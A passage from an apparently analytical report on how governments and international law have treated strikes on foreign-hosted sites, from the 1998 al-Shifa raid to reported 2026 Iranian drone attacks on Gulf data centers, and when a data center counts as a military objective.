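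Sudan was also badly placed to complain because it was accused of allowing Iranian arms exports, which broke a binding resolution. Even governments that disliked the strikes therefore had no wish to protect the cargo. Training an AI model or selling computing power to banks breaks no such rule, so in the peacetime case and the civilian wartime case the host could open the site to inspectors without embarrassment. In the military wartime case it might hesitate, as Khartoum did, because an inspection could show that the host had let a belligerent run its war from neutral territory.

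Complaints from the likely hosts would be harder to ignore than Sudan's were. The UAE, Malaysia and Norway are major trading partners of the countries whose support they would need, and none of their leaders is wanted by the International Criminal Court. But a government that advertises itself as a safe place for servers has a commercial reason to describe an explosion as a fire. Sudan also kept quiet in 2009, for its own reasons. As long as the attacker made no public claim, this would do little harm to the host's legal position, although the host would lose time in which to collect evidence. Once the attacker publicly asserted a right to strike, the host would need to object in writing and ask the UN to circulate the letter.

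## Openly claimed strikes in third countries and the reactions to them

Israel never explained its reported strikes in Sudan, so other governments had no legal justification to respond to. Other attackers have admitted their strikes and given reasons. Six of these strikes are useful comparisons for an attack on compute, because each hit something in the host country that belonged, or allegedly belonged, to someone else. They took place in Tunis in 1985, Khartoum in 1998, Ecuador in 2008, Baghdad in 2020 and Qatar twice in 2025. Raids on nuclear reactors such as Iraq's Osirak are less comparable, because the reactors belonged to the states where they stood.

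### The PLO headquarters in Tunis

Tunisia took in the leaders of the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1982, with American encouragement, after Israel's invasion of Lebanon drove them out of Beirut. On 25 September 1985, gunmen killed three Israelis on a yacht in Cyprus. Israel blamed the PLO, and on 1 October its aircraft bombed the organization's headquarters in a southern suburb of Tunis. Around 60 or more people died, including Tunisians. Israel immediately claimed responsibility and called the raid self-defense. Its ambassador to the UN, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that a country must stop attacks organized on its soil.

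Nobody disputed that the PLO had its headquarters there, but the UN Security Council rejected the justification. On 4 October it voted 14 to none for *Resolution 573 (1985)*, which condemned the raid as an "act of armed aggression" against Tunisian territory, urged other states to dissuade Israel from further raids, and declared that Tunisia had a right to reparations. The paragraph on reparations mentions that Israel had claimed responsibility for the damage, whereas Sudan never had such an admission to rely on.

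The United States abstained. Earlier in the same debate it had cast the only vote against letting the PLO take part with the rights of a member state, and the White House had at first called the raid a legitimate response to terrorism. But Tunisia had a friendly government, which was hosting the PLO partly as a favor to Washington.

The resolution had little practical effect. There is no sign that Israel paid Tunisia anything, and Israel attacked in Tunisia again in 1988, when its commandos killed al-Wazir.

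### A medicine factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's network, bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 250 people, 12 of them Americans. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and, at almost the same time, at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The missiles killed one person at the factory and injured others.

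The same day, the American ambassador, Bill Richardson, reported the strikes to the Security Council under Article 51. In the *Letter dated 20 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 1998), he told the Council that bin Laden's organization had support facilities in Sudan, including one that had produced chemical weapons, and was preparing further attacks. He added that the United States had acted only after "repeated efforts" to convince Sudan and the Taliban to shut these activities down. This is much the same as the "unwilling or unable" argument, though he did not use those words.

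Richardson did not name the factory, the chemical or the owner. He also did not say that the United States had ever asked Sudan about this particular plant. In the Oil Platforms case five years later, the International Court of Justice counted a similar omission against the United States.

The United States did not accuse Sudan of attacking it. President Bill Clinton described bin Laden's groups as "a network not sponsored by any State", in a statement collected by the Acronym Institute. Bin Laden had left Sudan for Afghanistan in 1996. Sudan's defense minister later claimed that Sudan had offered to hand him over to the United States, but the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence of such an offer.

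The factory was a target because of claims that it made an ingredient of nerve gas and that bin Laden had a stake in it. Both claims weakened within days.

### The soil sample

The first claim depended on soil that an agent had collected near the factory. An American laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical that appears late in the production of the nerve agent VX. According to The Independent, an American official also said that the US government had seen no commercial products from the plant and that Sudanese soldiers patrolled its perimeter. Reporters reached the ruins within hours and learned that the military did not own the plant. A UN committee had approved a contract that year for the plant to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq.

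The owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own tests of samples from the ruins. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, an article for a chemists' magazine, explained how European laboratories ran them. They first added EMPTA to Sudanese soil to see how long it lasted, and after five days they could recover less than 2 percent. But EMPTA breaks down into another chemical, EMPA, which probably lasts for years. British scientists had found a close relative of EMPA in soil from a Kurdish village four years after an attack with the nerve agent sarin. The samples from the factory contained neither chemical.

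These results count against the American claim but don't disprove it. Idris paid for the tests, and nobody could compare his samples with the American one because Washington did not release the details. Officials said they had the American sample analyzed about a month after an agent collected it. Judging by the experiment, little EMPTA should have remained by then unless the soil was heavily contaminated or had been stored in a way that slowed the breakdown.

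Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that even if the sample was sound, it showed only that the chemical had been present months before the attack. An object is a lawful target only if it serves a military purpose at the time it is attacked. The same problem would arise if an attacker bombed a data center in August because a rival's lab had trained a model there in June.

Some people inside the American government also had doubts. In September 1998, a Republican member of Congress cited a New York Times report that raised serious questions about the decision (Congressional Record, 1998). The newspaper reported on the internal disagreements again a year later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb first, ask questions later?* observed that by then there was persuasive evidence that the plant had been making medicines.

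In a 2001 trial, Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, described work on chemical weapons in Khartoum. An article in the New York Review of Books called his testimony partial but striking support for what the Clinton administration had said in 1998, though it left open the possibility that the missiles hit the wrong site.

The 9/11 Commission's staff found no senior Clinton adviser who dissented from the decision, even with hindsight, according to a hearing transcript reposted by RRojas Databank.

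### Sudan asks for an inspection

Three days after the missiles landed in 1998, Sudan sent the Security Council four documents rebutting the charge, which are listed in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998). It wanted the UN to send inspectors. In 2009, by contrast, the government delayed and contradicted itself over the desert convoys.

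Arab governments supported the request, and in September Lebanon's ambassador to the UN gave the Council a draft resolution on their behalf demanding an investigation. According to the Mail & Guardian, the members held a preliminary discussion and agreed only to keep talking. The United States said an investigation was unnecessary because its intelligence had already proved the point. At the end of the month, Sudan's foreign minister complained in the General Assembly about American opposition.

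The United Nations' *Letter dated 13 November 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998) repeats Sudan's request for a commission of inquiry. In December Sudan circulated a study of the evidence by Michael Barletta, an American researcher on weapons proliferation, and in 1999 it sent the UN articles from The Washington Post and The New York Times. Human Rights Watch later reported that the Council had never taken up the request and that Sudan appeared to have dropped it to improve relations.

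Friendly governments avoided examining the American claims closely. In February 1999 a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain had any independent information to confirm Clinton's assurances, and if not, why it had not accepted Sudan's invitation to inspect. The minister began her answer by repeating that the United States had said it had compelling evidence (Hansard, 1999). In Dublin, a statement to parliament described the strike as clearly a response to the embassy bombings, then acknowledged the questions about the plant (Oireachtas, 1998).

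Sudan's openness therefore did little to help it. A state that invites inspectors into a bombed data center could likewise get no inquiry if the attacker is a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

### What the owner recovered

The second American claim, about bin Laden's stake in the plant, changed several times. The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010) sets out the sequence. On the day of the strike, the defense secretary said that bin Laden had some financial interest in the plant. An unnamed intelligence official said that bin Laden had given money to Sudan's military-industrial complex, and that the plant was believed to be part of it. Three days later, the national security adviser said that bin Laden had provided "key financial help" for the plant.

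According to Idris's complaint, the government did not know who owned the factory when it fired, learned his name within three days, and then began telling reporters that he was bin Laden's agent or front man. The court took Idris's account as true because it was deciding only whether the case could go ahead. It never ruled on what the factory made.

The United States froze about $24 million of Idris's bank deposits after the strike, and when he sued in 1999, it released the money instead of defending the freeze in court.

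The factory's owner received no compensation. The CIA refused his requests for payment and a retraction. He sued for $50 million in the Court of Federal Claims, which dismissed the case, ruling that the owner of property the president has designated as an enemy target has no right to compensation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A bill in Congress to compensate the victims died in committee.

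In his second lawsuit Idris eventually dropped the demand for money and asked for a retraction and a declaration that the United States had broken international law. All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit ruled against him in June 2010. Five held that courts may not review whether a president's decision to use force was wise, because this is a "political question" that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The other four agreed only with the result.

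The owner of a data center that the United States bombed by mistake would probably face the same obstacles in an American court. The case would be bigger because dozens of customers and perhaps American lenders would also lose money, but the legal question would be the same. The owner's home government could still bring an international claim if it were willing to.

Al-Shifa also resembles a commercial data center because it had a real civilian use. Idris's company claimed to make over half of the medicines used in Sudan. Critics have blamed the strike for many deaths from untreated disease, but nobody has established a figure. A defender of the strike might argue that such harm is hard to predict, but the harm from cutting off hospitals that run on a cloud service would be much easier to foresee.

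### The camp in Ecuador

Colombia's March 2008 raid on a FARC camp in Ecuador had much better evidence behind it. The camp was where Colombia said it was, and Colombian forces brought back the body of the rebel commander Raúl Reyes and several computers. Interpol found that Colombia had not altered the files on them. Colombia claimed that it had acted in self-defense and had not violated Ecuador's sovereignty.

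Ecuador and Venezuela broke off relations with Colombia and sent troops to their borders. Ecuador took its complaint to the Organization of American States (OAS), whose founding treaty is stricter than the UN Charter. Article 21 of the OAS treaty bars a state from using force on another's territory "on any grounds whatever".

Within days, on 5 March, the OAS Permanent Council found that Colombian forces had entered Ecuador without consent and violated its sovereignty, according to *CP/RES. 930 (1632/08)* (2008). The council did not use the word "condemn", but Ecuador's foreign minister still called the resolution a triumph. The United States was the only government in the hemisphere that openly supported Colombia, according to CounterVortex, a left-wing news site. MercoPress' *OAS resolution eases tension between Colombia and Ecuador* (2008) reported that Colombia accepted the finding.

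After Colombia's raid into Ecuador, a commission of ambassadors visited both countries. Meanwhile, their presidents shook hands at a regional summit in the Dominican Republic on 7 March, the news agency IPS reported. Ten days later, the region's foreign ministers rejected the raid and noted Colombia's apology and its promise not to repeat it, according to VOA's *Organization of American States Rejects Colombian Raid into Ecuador*.

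Ecuador and Colombia remained at odds after the immediate crisis and did not fully restore relations until late 2010. An Ecuadorian judge ordered the arrest of Juan Manuel Santos, who was Colombia's defense minister at the time of the raid and its president when relations were restored. Ecuador also complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights over the death of an Ecuadorian in the camp. It was the first complaint by one state against another that the commission agreed to hear, but Ecuador later dropped the case.

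### An Iranian general in Baghdad

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike on two vehicles leaving Baghdad's airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and nine others. The others included Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, a senior official in a militia force that was part of the Iraqi state. This case comes closest to a strike on a rival's compute in a third country, because the target belonged to a rival government and the host had not attacked anyone.

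The American explanation shifted, as it had over al-Shifa. President Donald Trump and his officials first spoke of imminent attacks, and Trump said Soleimani had planned to attack four embassies. The defense secretary then said he had not seen specific evidence of such a plan. In its 8 January letter to the Security Council, the United States relied mainly on a series of earlier attacks by Iran and the militias it supported.

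American troops were in Iraq at the government's invitation to fight the Islamic State. Iraq's prime minister protested that killing Soleimani broke the terms of their stay. Iraq complained to the Security Council, and on 5 January its parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to expel foreign troops. Many Sunni and Kurdish members stayed away from the vote. Trump threatened Iraq with sanctions if it forced the Americans out. The troops stayed, but a year later their numbers had roughly halved.

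The Council adopted nothing. In July of that year, Agnès Callamard, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, concluded that the strike was unlawful. She thought it was the first time a state had claimed self-defense to justify attacking another state's official in a third state.

Iran's retaliation also took place in Iraq. On 8 January it fired ballistic missiles at two bases there where American troops were stationed, and more than 100 of the troops suffered brain injuries. A host state that cannot prevent a strike on its territory may also be unable to prevent retaliation there.

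### Two strikes on Qatar in eleven weeks

American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The next day Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. Iran had sent a warning beforehand, the Americans had moved most of their aircraft, and nobody was hurt. Iran said it had used as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs and meant no harm to Qatar.

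Iran explicitly presented its attack on Al Udeid as retaliation, as Redaelli and Bultrini note, though its officials also invoked self-defense. Matching the number of bombs dropped on the nuclear sites looks more like retaliation than self-defense. The bombers had flown from the United States, so Iran could not justify the strike by saying they took off from Al Udeid.

Qatar condemned Iran's attack on Al Udeid as a violation of its sovereignty, though it did not dispute that the base was a major American installation. It also stressed the danger to civilian areas and reserved the right to respond. Its Gulf neighbors condemned the attack too. But within hours Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran that Qatar had helped to arrange, and Iran's president expressed regret to Qatar's emir. The Security Council took no action.

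On 9 September Israeli aircraft bombed a residential compound in Doha where Hamas leaders were discussing an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. The leaders survived, but the strike killed five lower-ranking Hamas members and a Qatari security officer. Netanyahu, by then prime minister, took full responsibility. He cited the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and a shooting in Jerusalem the day before the strike, and compared the strike with America's pursuit of al-Qaeda after 2001. Israel did not need to prove where the Hamas leaders were, because Qatar openly hosted their office, as the United States had wanted.

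Two days later the Security Council issued a non-binding press statement, which required the agreement of all 15 members, including the United States. It condemned the strikes and described Doha as the territory of a key mediator, but did not name Israel. The leaders of Arab and Muslim countries then met in Doha to support Qatar.

On 29 September Netanyahu called Qatar's prime minister from the White House, with Trump beside him. According to the American account, Netanyahu expressed regret for the officer's death, admitted that Israel had violated Qatar's sovereignty, and promised not to do so again. The same day, Trump signed an executive order that treats any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to the peace and security of the United States, and promises a response that may include military force. A data center could well count as critical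 infrastructure. The order is less firm than a Senate-approved treaty, a later president can revoke it, and it did not keep Iran from firing at Qatar in 2026.

### The six strikes compared

| Strike | Target | Stated ground | Evidence | Host's response | UN or regional response | Later consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunis, 1985, by Israel | PLO headquarters | Self-defense after killings in Cyprus | PLO's presence undisputed | Complaint to the Security Council | Council condemned the raid 14–0; the US abstained | No known reparations; second raid in 1988 |
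| Khartoum, 1998, by the US | Privately owned medicine factory | Self-defense after the embassy bombings | One soil sample; changing claims about the owner | Repeated requests for UN inspectors | No decision | Owner's lawsuits failed; US released his frozen money |
| Ecuador, 2008, by Colombia | FARC camp | Self-defense | Commander's body and computers | Broke off relations; complaint to the OAS | OAS found a violation of sovereignty; ministers rejected the raid | Apology and promise; full relations in 2010 |
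| Baghdad, 2020, by the US | Iranian general | Self-defense against Iran and its militias | Identity undisputed; imminent plot unproven | Complaint to the Council; vote to expel foreign troops | No decision | Iranian missiles hit bases in Iraq; US troops stayed |
| Al Udeid, 2025, by Iran | American air base | Retaliation and self-defense | Base undisputed | Protest; reserved the right to respond | Gulf states condemned it; no Council decision | Ceasefire within hours; Iranian regret |
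| Doha, 2025, by Israel | Hamas leaders | Response to Hamas attacks | Hamas's presence undisputed | Protest; summit in Doha | Council statement condemned the strikes without naming Israel | Israeli apology; US security promise |

### Why the reactions differed

The veto explains much of the difference in these reactions. The Security Council adopted nothing on the American strikes in Khartoum and Baghdad. Israel has no veto and usually relies on the American one, but the United States withheld that protection over Tunis and Doha, and the Council condemned both raids. Colombia had American support, but no country can veto an OAS resolution.

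Iran's strike on Al Udeid doesn't fit this pattern. Iran has no veto, and although Russia or China might have used theirs to protect it, neither had to decide. Qatar had suffered no deaths and had more to gain from a quick end to the war than from a Security Council vote. The Council's inaction can therefore reflect what the host wants.

Allies helped the host only when the attacker needed something from them. Tunisia, Qatar and Iraq were all friends of the United States, and Iraq had thousands of American troops on its soil, but in Iraq the United States had fired the missile. A country hosting American compute could therefore expect strong support from Washington against Iran or China, much less certain support against Israel, and none if the United States struck a Chinese lab's rented chips.

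Qatar's role as mediator is harder to separate from its other advantages. The Council mentioned this role, and bombing people who had gathered to consider an American proposal embarrassed the United States directly. But Qatar also hosts the largest American base in the region and is very rich. Some compute hosts could claim a similar role. Malaysia helped arrange a ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia in July 2025, and the UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. This role probably would not protect a server hall that had nothing to do with the talks.

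The number of deaths is a poor predictor of the reaction to a strike. The raid on Tunis killed dozens of people and, as one would expect, brought the harshest resolution. But a strike that killed six people in Doha drew a statement from the whole Council, while one that killed ten in Baghdad drew none. No inspection followed the destruction of a country's main medicine factory.

The quality of an attacker's evidence did not determine whether it was condemned. Israel was right about where the PLO and Hamas were, and Colombia was right about the camp, but other governments still objected to the violation of the host's territory. The United States had the weakest evidence, for its strike on al-Shifa, but it held a Security Council veto and was not condemned. The poor evidence did keep the strike in the newspapers for more than a year, and it gave later governments an example of intelligence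 failure to cite.

An attacker that bombed a data center would probably struggle to prove what the tenant had been computing. The United States had a similar problem after it bombed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan in 1998 and tried to prove that the plant was linked to chemical weapons. A training camp is easier to identify because photographs can show it.

Colombia apologized when it wanted the troops to leave its border and trade to resume, and Israel apologized when it needed American support for a plan to end the Gaza war. Neither apology resulted from a court order. A host deciding how to respond to a strike may get more from suspending something the attacker values than from a long legal complaint, though Sudan had nothing like that to suspend.

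### What six hand-picked cases cannot show

Six cases are too few to separate five possible causes, particularly when the causes occur together, as they do in Qatar. Government reactions are part of what makes a strike famous, so a different selection might also give a different impression. Turkey's raids on Kurdish fighters in Iraq and Israel's strikes in Syria before 2024 were far more numerous, and most drew brief protests or none.

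The list also leaves out strikes that governments considered but didn't carry out. Clinton approved the attack on al-Shifa but removed a second Sudanese target, a business that officials believed bin Laden owned. If fear of the reaction stops a government from bombing a site, no incident appears on the list, so the list will tend to understate how much condemnation matters.

Reactions are also poor evidence of what governments think the law is. In Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the "Unwilling or Unable" Test?*, Heller suggested that Denmark seemed to reject the test, since it had supported strikes only in Iraq. A reader replied that Denmark's reasons were political, citing its prime minister's statement that international law was not the obstacle. Similarly, the United States did not give up its own claim to strike terrorists abroad when it abstained in the vote on Tunis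 and agreed to the statement on Doha.

None of the targets was a commercial site with customers in several countries. Al-Shifa came closest, but its products went mostly to Sudanese patients. None of the strikes set two nuclear-armed powers against each other, as an American attack on Chinese compute in Malaysia would. After such an attack, the United States and China could each veto a Security Council resolution that favored the other.

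## Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day, Iranian drones set fire to two Amazon data centers in the UAE. According to UNIDIR, this was the first documented time that anyone had deliberately hit commercial data centers in a military operation. It is also the closest any state has come to attacking a rival's AI compute in a third country.

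### Two fires and some debris

Before sunrise on 1 March, Shahed drones carrying explosives crashed into two sites run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Falling debris damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. According to Just Security, it was unclear whether the drone in Bahrain had narrowly missed the data center or hit a different target nearby. Some later accounts, including *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), date the strikes to 2 March.

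Amazon said in a statement quoted by The Intercept that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that the water used to fight the fires had caused further damage. People in the UAE could not open banking, payment and food-delivery apps. Amazon advised its customers to back up their data and move their work to regions outside the conflict.

Repairs were slow. The Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March. In September, more than six months after the attack, Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region, according to The Straits Times.

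American and Israeli forces responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centers in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. These were on enemy territory, so there was no third country to object.

### What Iran said about the targets

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. It did not explain how an attack would do that. Hickey and colleagues report that Iran also claimed, more definitely, that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

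No public evidence supports that claim. Amazon does work for the Pentagon. It is one of four companies on a $9 billion military cloud contract, and it hosts the Maven Smart System, software that helps American forces choose targets. American forces also reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up their airstrikes on Iran, and Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's data centers. But none of these reports places any military work in the Gulf.

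There are reasons to doubt that the Amazon sites held much US military data. The Pentagon requires its cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American military premises unless an official approves an exception. Microsoft and Amazon run cloud regions for the Pentagon alone, and Microsoft's are in Iowa and Virginia. But armed forces want AI computing close to the battlefield because distance causes delay. Just Security therefore thinks that if any military used the Amazon sites, it was more likely running AI software there than storing data.

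RUSI's researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew either way, and they suggest other motives. The Gulf states have spent years presenting themselves as a safe place to invest, and the strikes damaged that reputation. American technology companies also drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so hitting one put pressure on President Trump. Iran could have frightened investors by bombing a site that Alibaba or another Chinese company uses in the region, but that would not have hurt Washington.

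On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of dozens of facilities in the region, titled "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The list included offices as well as data centers and named Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Iran was now threatening sites because of who owned them, although under the law of armed conflict, whether a building is a lawful target depends on what it is used for.

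### When a data center is a military objective

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines a military objective. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law. An object can qualify through its nature, location, purpose or use. A barracks qualifies by its nature, and a data center inside a closed military area might qualify by its location. The relevant criteria for a commercial data center are its current use and its purpose, meaning what its users intend to do with it later.

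Whichever criterion applies, the object must contribute effectively to military action. In their Just Security analysis, the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt consider this a fairly low bar. A data center meets it by storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI, but not by keeping the personnel files of park rangers, even if the rangers work for an army agency. The test depends on the work done in each building, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon data center a lawful target.

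Destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage, and Klonowska and Schmitt think most disputes will be about this requirement. The advantage may come later, but it must be concrete, and a vague hope of hurting the enemy is not enough. If an army keeps copies of its data at three sites and the enemy destroys one, Klonowska and Schmitt would still call the advantage definite, though small. UNIDIR also thinks that the existence of backups should not affect this part of the test.

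Backups matter more under the law on self-defense, because a strike is probably not necessary if backups let the attack continue. A strike on a data center in a third country can therefore hit a lawful target and still violate the UN Charter.

### Why past training is not enough

The test applies at the moment of the attack. This matters especially for AI because a company may train a model in one data center before an army uses it somewhere else. Anthropic trained Claude partly in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana that holds 500,000 chips. The Intercept asked whether that made the building equivalent to a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said it depends on what the site is being used for when the bomb hits. If engineers there are still adjusting the model for military use, for example to classify objects better, the site could be a target.

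Just Security reaches the same conclusion. Once the army has a copy of the weights, destroying the chips that produced them does not take the model away, whereas destroying a bomb factory stops it from making more bombs.

A model still in training is harder to classify. The attacker would have to rely on purpose, and Klonowska and Schmitt speak of military use that is almost certain to follow. A lab building a targeting model under a defense contract probably meets that standard, but one building a general model for millions of customers probably does not, even though the rival's army may become one of them.

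### How sure the attacker must be

Under the prevailing view, an attacker that doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian, and the Pentagon's manual tells commanders to do so. The attacker must resolve any doubt before it strikes. If Iran hit the Amazon sites to find out what they were used for, as it says it did, it broke this rule.

Iran probably suspected that the Americans were using the sites. Klonowska and Schmitt note that some doubt is normal in war. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the target's value, the strike's chance of success, and how many civilians would suffer if the information was wrong. They conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not about to have one, but they do not decide whether that was the case.

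Moffet and Travers, of Queen's University Belfast, go further and call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. That is harder to prove, because a conviction would require showing that the people who ordered the strikes meant to hit civilian objects, and nobody outside Iran knows what they believed. But Iran seems likely to have breached the ordinary rule on doubt, since it has published nothing to support its suspicion and its first explanation implied that it did not know what the sites were for.

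Future attackers will also struggle to show that a data center is doing military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers, and work moves between buildings without outsiders noticing. Even the companies may not know what their customers are running. Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their services. If the operator cannot tell, a foreign air force will rarely have enough evidence to overcome the presumption that the site is civilian. This protects the banks and hospitals that use the same machines, but it also gives armies a reason to hide their work among that of civilian customers.

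### Armies and banks in one building

Suppose the attacker knows that a building holds 10,000 servers, of which 500 run the rival's targeting software and the rest serve banks, airlines and a hospital group. Lawyers call such a building a dual-use object. The dominant view is that the whole building is a military objective, because the law has only two categories, military and civilian.

The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions also requires the attacker to do what it feasibly can to avoid or reduce that harm, for example by choosing another weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether harm to the 9,500 civilian servers counts under these rules.

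A data center might hold 500 military servers alongside servers used by banks. The United States and Israel think that if an attacker cannot hit one part of an object without damaging the rest, it may treat the whole object as military. It would have to consider harm to the staff, the apartment block next door and anyone else nearby, but it could ignore the loss of the banks' servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds the opposite view, which is also widely accepted. Under that view, an attacker must weigh the loss of the civilian servers against the value of destroying the 500, and consider whether it could reach the 500 in a narrower way, perhaps by a cyberattack or by hitting only one end of the building.

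In practice, the American view would usually permit such a strike, while the Red Cross's view would often forbid it, especially if the army had backups and would lose little.

Both sides agree that some indirect harm counts. The attacker would have to take into account any foreseeable deaths caused by the hospital group losing its patient records. Inconvenience, such as a customer in Dubai being unable to see a bank balance, does not count, but hunger caused by a long outage would. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's function counts when it has no physical effects, or whether data is itself an object that an attacker can unlawfully destroy.

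An attacker can often truthfully say it did not know which services a data center supported. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, advise companies to tell potential attackers which civilian services their sites support and what harm an attack would cause. A government that had received this notice could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Moffet and Travers would forbid most strikes on data centers that serve both military and civilian customers. They argue that explosives cannot pick out particular servers, so an attack on a mostly civilian data center is indiscriminate even if it has a military customer. They draw on a rule in the Tallinn Manual about cyberattacks that could have hit the military servers alone. The comparison is imperfect because bombs cannot do that, and the dominant view treats the building as a single target. Their stronger argument is that essential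 services depend on the servers. Software now manages transport, electricity and desalination, and Gulf cities drink desalinated water. A strike that stopped the water supply would probably be disproportionate on either view.

An army that rents servers must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, which could mean keeping its work out of buildings that civilians rely on. South Korea has a separate data center for its armed forces, so North Korean attacks on that center in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that only the big commercial clouds can supply the chips and storage it needs. Even if an army ignores its duty to protect civilians, the attacker must still observe proportionality.

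Engineers who maintain a site with both civilian and military uses remain civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive attacker might claim that people who refine AI models for identifying military targets are taking a direct part.

### Applying the test to the two wartime cases

In the civilian wartime case, all the customers are civilians, so the data center's present use contributes nothing to military action. The rival's army could rent space there later, but the attacker would need evidence that it plans to. The site is therefore a civilian object that the attacker may not target, so the question of proportionality does not arise.

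The attacker might borrow the American argument that objects sustaining an enemy's war effort are military objectives. The United States has used this argument to defend bombing oil that paid for the Islamic State's operations. An attacker could say that a rival's AI companies fund the rival's war in the same way. Most governments and lawyers reject the argument, because nearly every profitable business in a country at war pays taxes to that state. A government that adopted it would also invite strikes on its own companies.

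If the rival's military uses the data center in wartime, that use makes the site a military objective, and destroying it would interrupt the rival's targeting or intelligence work. If the rival's army occupies a separate building, the remaining questions are the safety of the staff and the neighbors. If the army shares machines with a hospital group, the attacker's legal assessment depends on its lawyers' view of dual-use objects and on how quickly the rival could resume the work elsewhere. In either case, the host country can still object that a missile landed on its territory.

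Iran's bombardment made the UAE and Bahrain parties to an armed conflict with Iran, whether or not they wanted to be. After that, a data center holding their own armed forces' data could be a military objective even if the US military had never used it. A host that stores its defense ministry's files on the same campus as a foreign AI lab therefore gives an attacker an argument for striking the campus that the lab's presence alone would not.

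### Letters to New York

The Gulf governments presented themselves as bystanders. Daily Pakistan reported that the UAE denied that anyone had launched attacks on Iran directly from its bases. On 28 February Bahrain wrote on behalf of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states to the Security Council about the missiles and drones.

Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, answered Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain in three letters on 9 March. He called the strikes on American bases self-defense, according to Eghtesad Online's *Strikes on US Bases Deemed Legitimate Self-Defense* (2026). Iran (2026) told the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons that its operations had been "solely" against American bases, facilities and military assets that were a source of aggression.

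That defense, which other lawyers dispute even for the bases, doesn't mention commercial data centers. Iran could call them American "facilities" because Amazon is an American company, but Oil Platforms suggests that an attack on a company's property is not in itself an attack on the company's home state. Iran would also have to show that the sites were a source of aggression, and it has offered no evidence that they were.

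### Resolution 2817

On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which Bahrain had introduced for the Gulf states and Jordan. Thirteen members voted in favor, and China and Russia abstained. Qatar counted 136 co-sponsors. The Council condemned Iran's attacks on seven countries "in the strongest terms", called them a breach of international law and demanded that they stop. In the preamble it called them "armed attacks" and affirmed the right to self-defense, so the host countries did not have to argue that the attacks were grave enough to justify using force in response.

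The resolution does not mention data centers. In the preamble, the Council deplored the targeting of airports, energy installations, objects needed for producing and distributing food, and "critical civilian infrastructure". The Amazon sites probably belong in the last group, since banks and payment systems ran on them. The Council did not address whether an army's use of a commercial cloud would affect that classification.

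The sponsors also recalled a 1984 resolution, adopted during the Iran–Iraq war, that protected shipping to and from the ports of coastal states "that are not parties to the hostilities". This fitted their claim that they were not part of the war.

The Council did not impose sanctions or promise any action if the strikes continued. It also did not mention reparations, although it had declared in 1985 that Tunisia was entitled to them after Israel's raid on the PLO. The resolution does not mention the American and Israeli attack that began the war. China's ambassador gave this omission as his reason for abstaining, saying the text did not fully reflect the "root cause" of the conflict, according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. He also said China condemned attacks on civilians and non-military targets.

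Russia then proposed a draft that urged all parties to stop fighting without naming any of them. Four members voted for it, two voted against and nine abstained. Latvia's ambassador said she agreed with its aims but could not support a draft from a country that was breaking the same principles every day, referring to Russia's war in Ukraine.

Iran continued its attacks. On 19 March, *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reported new attacks and injured civilians. In June, after new American airstrikes, Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to WPLG's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026).

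### What the hosts did

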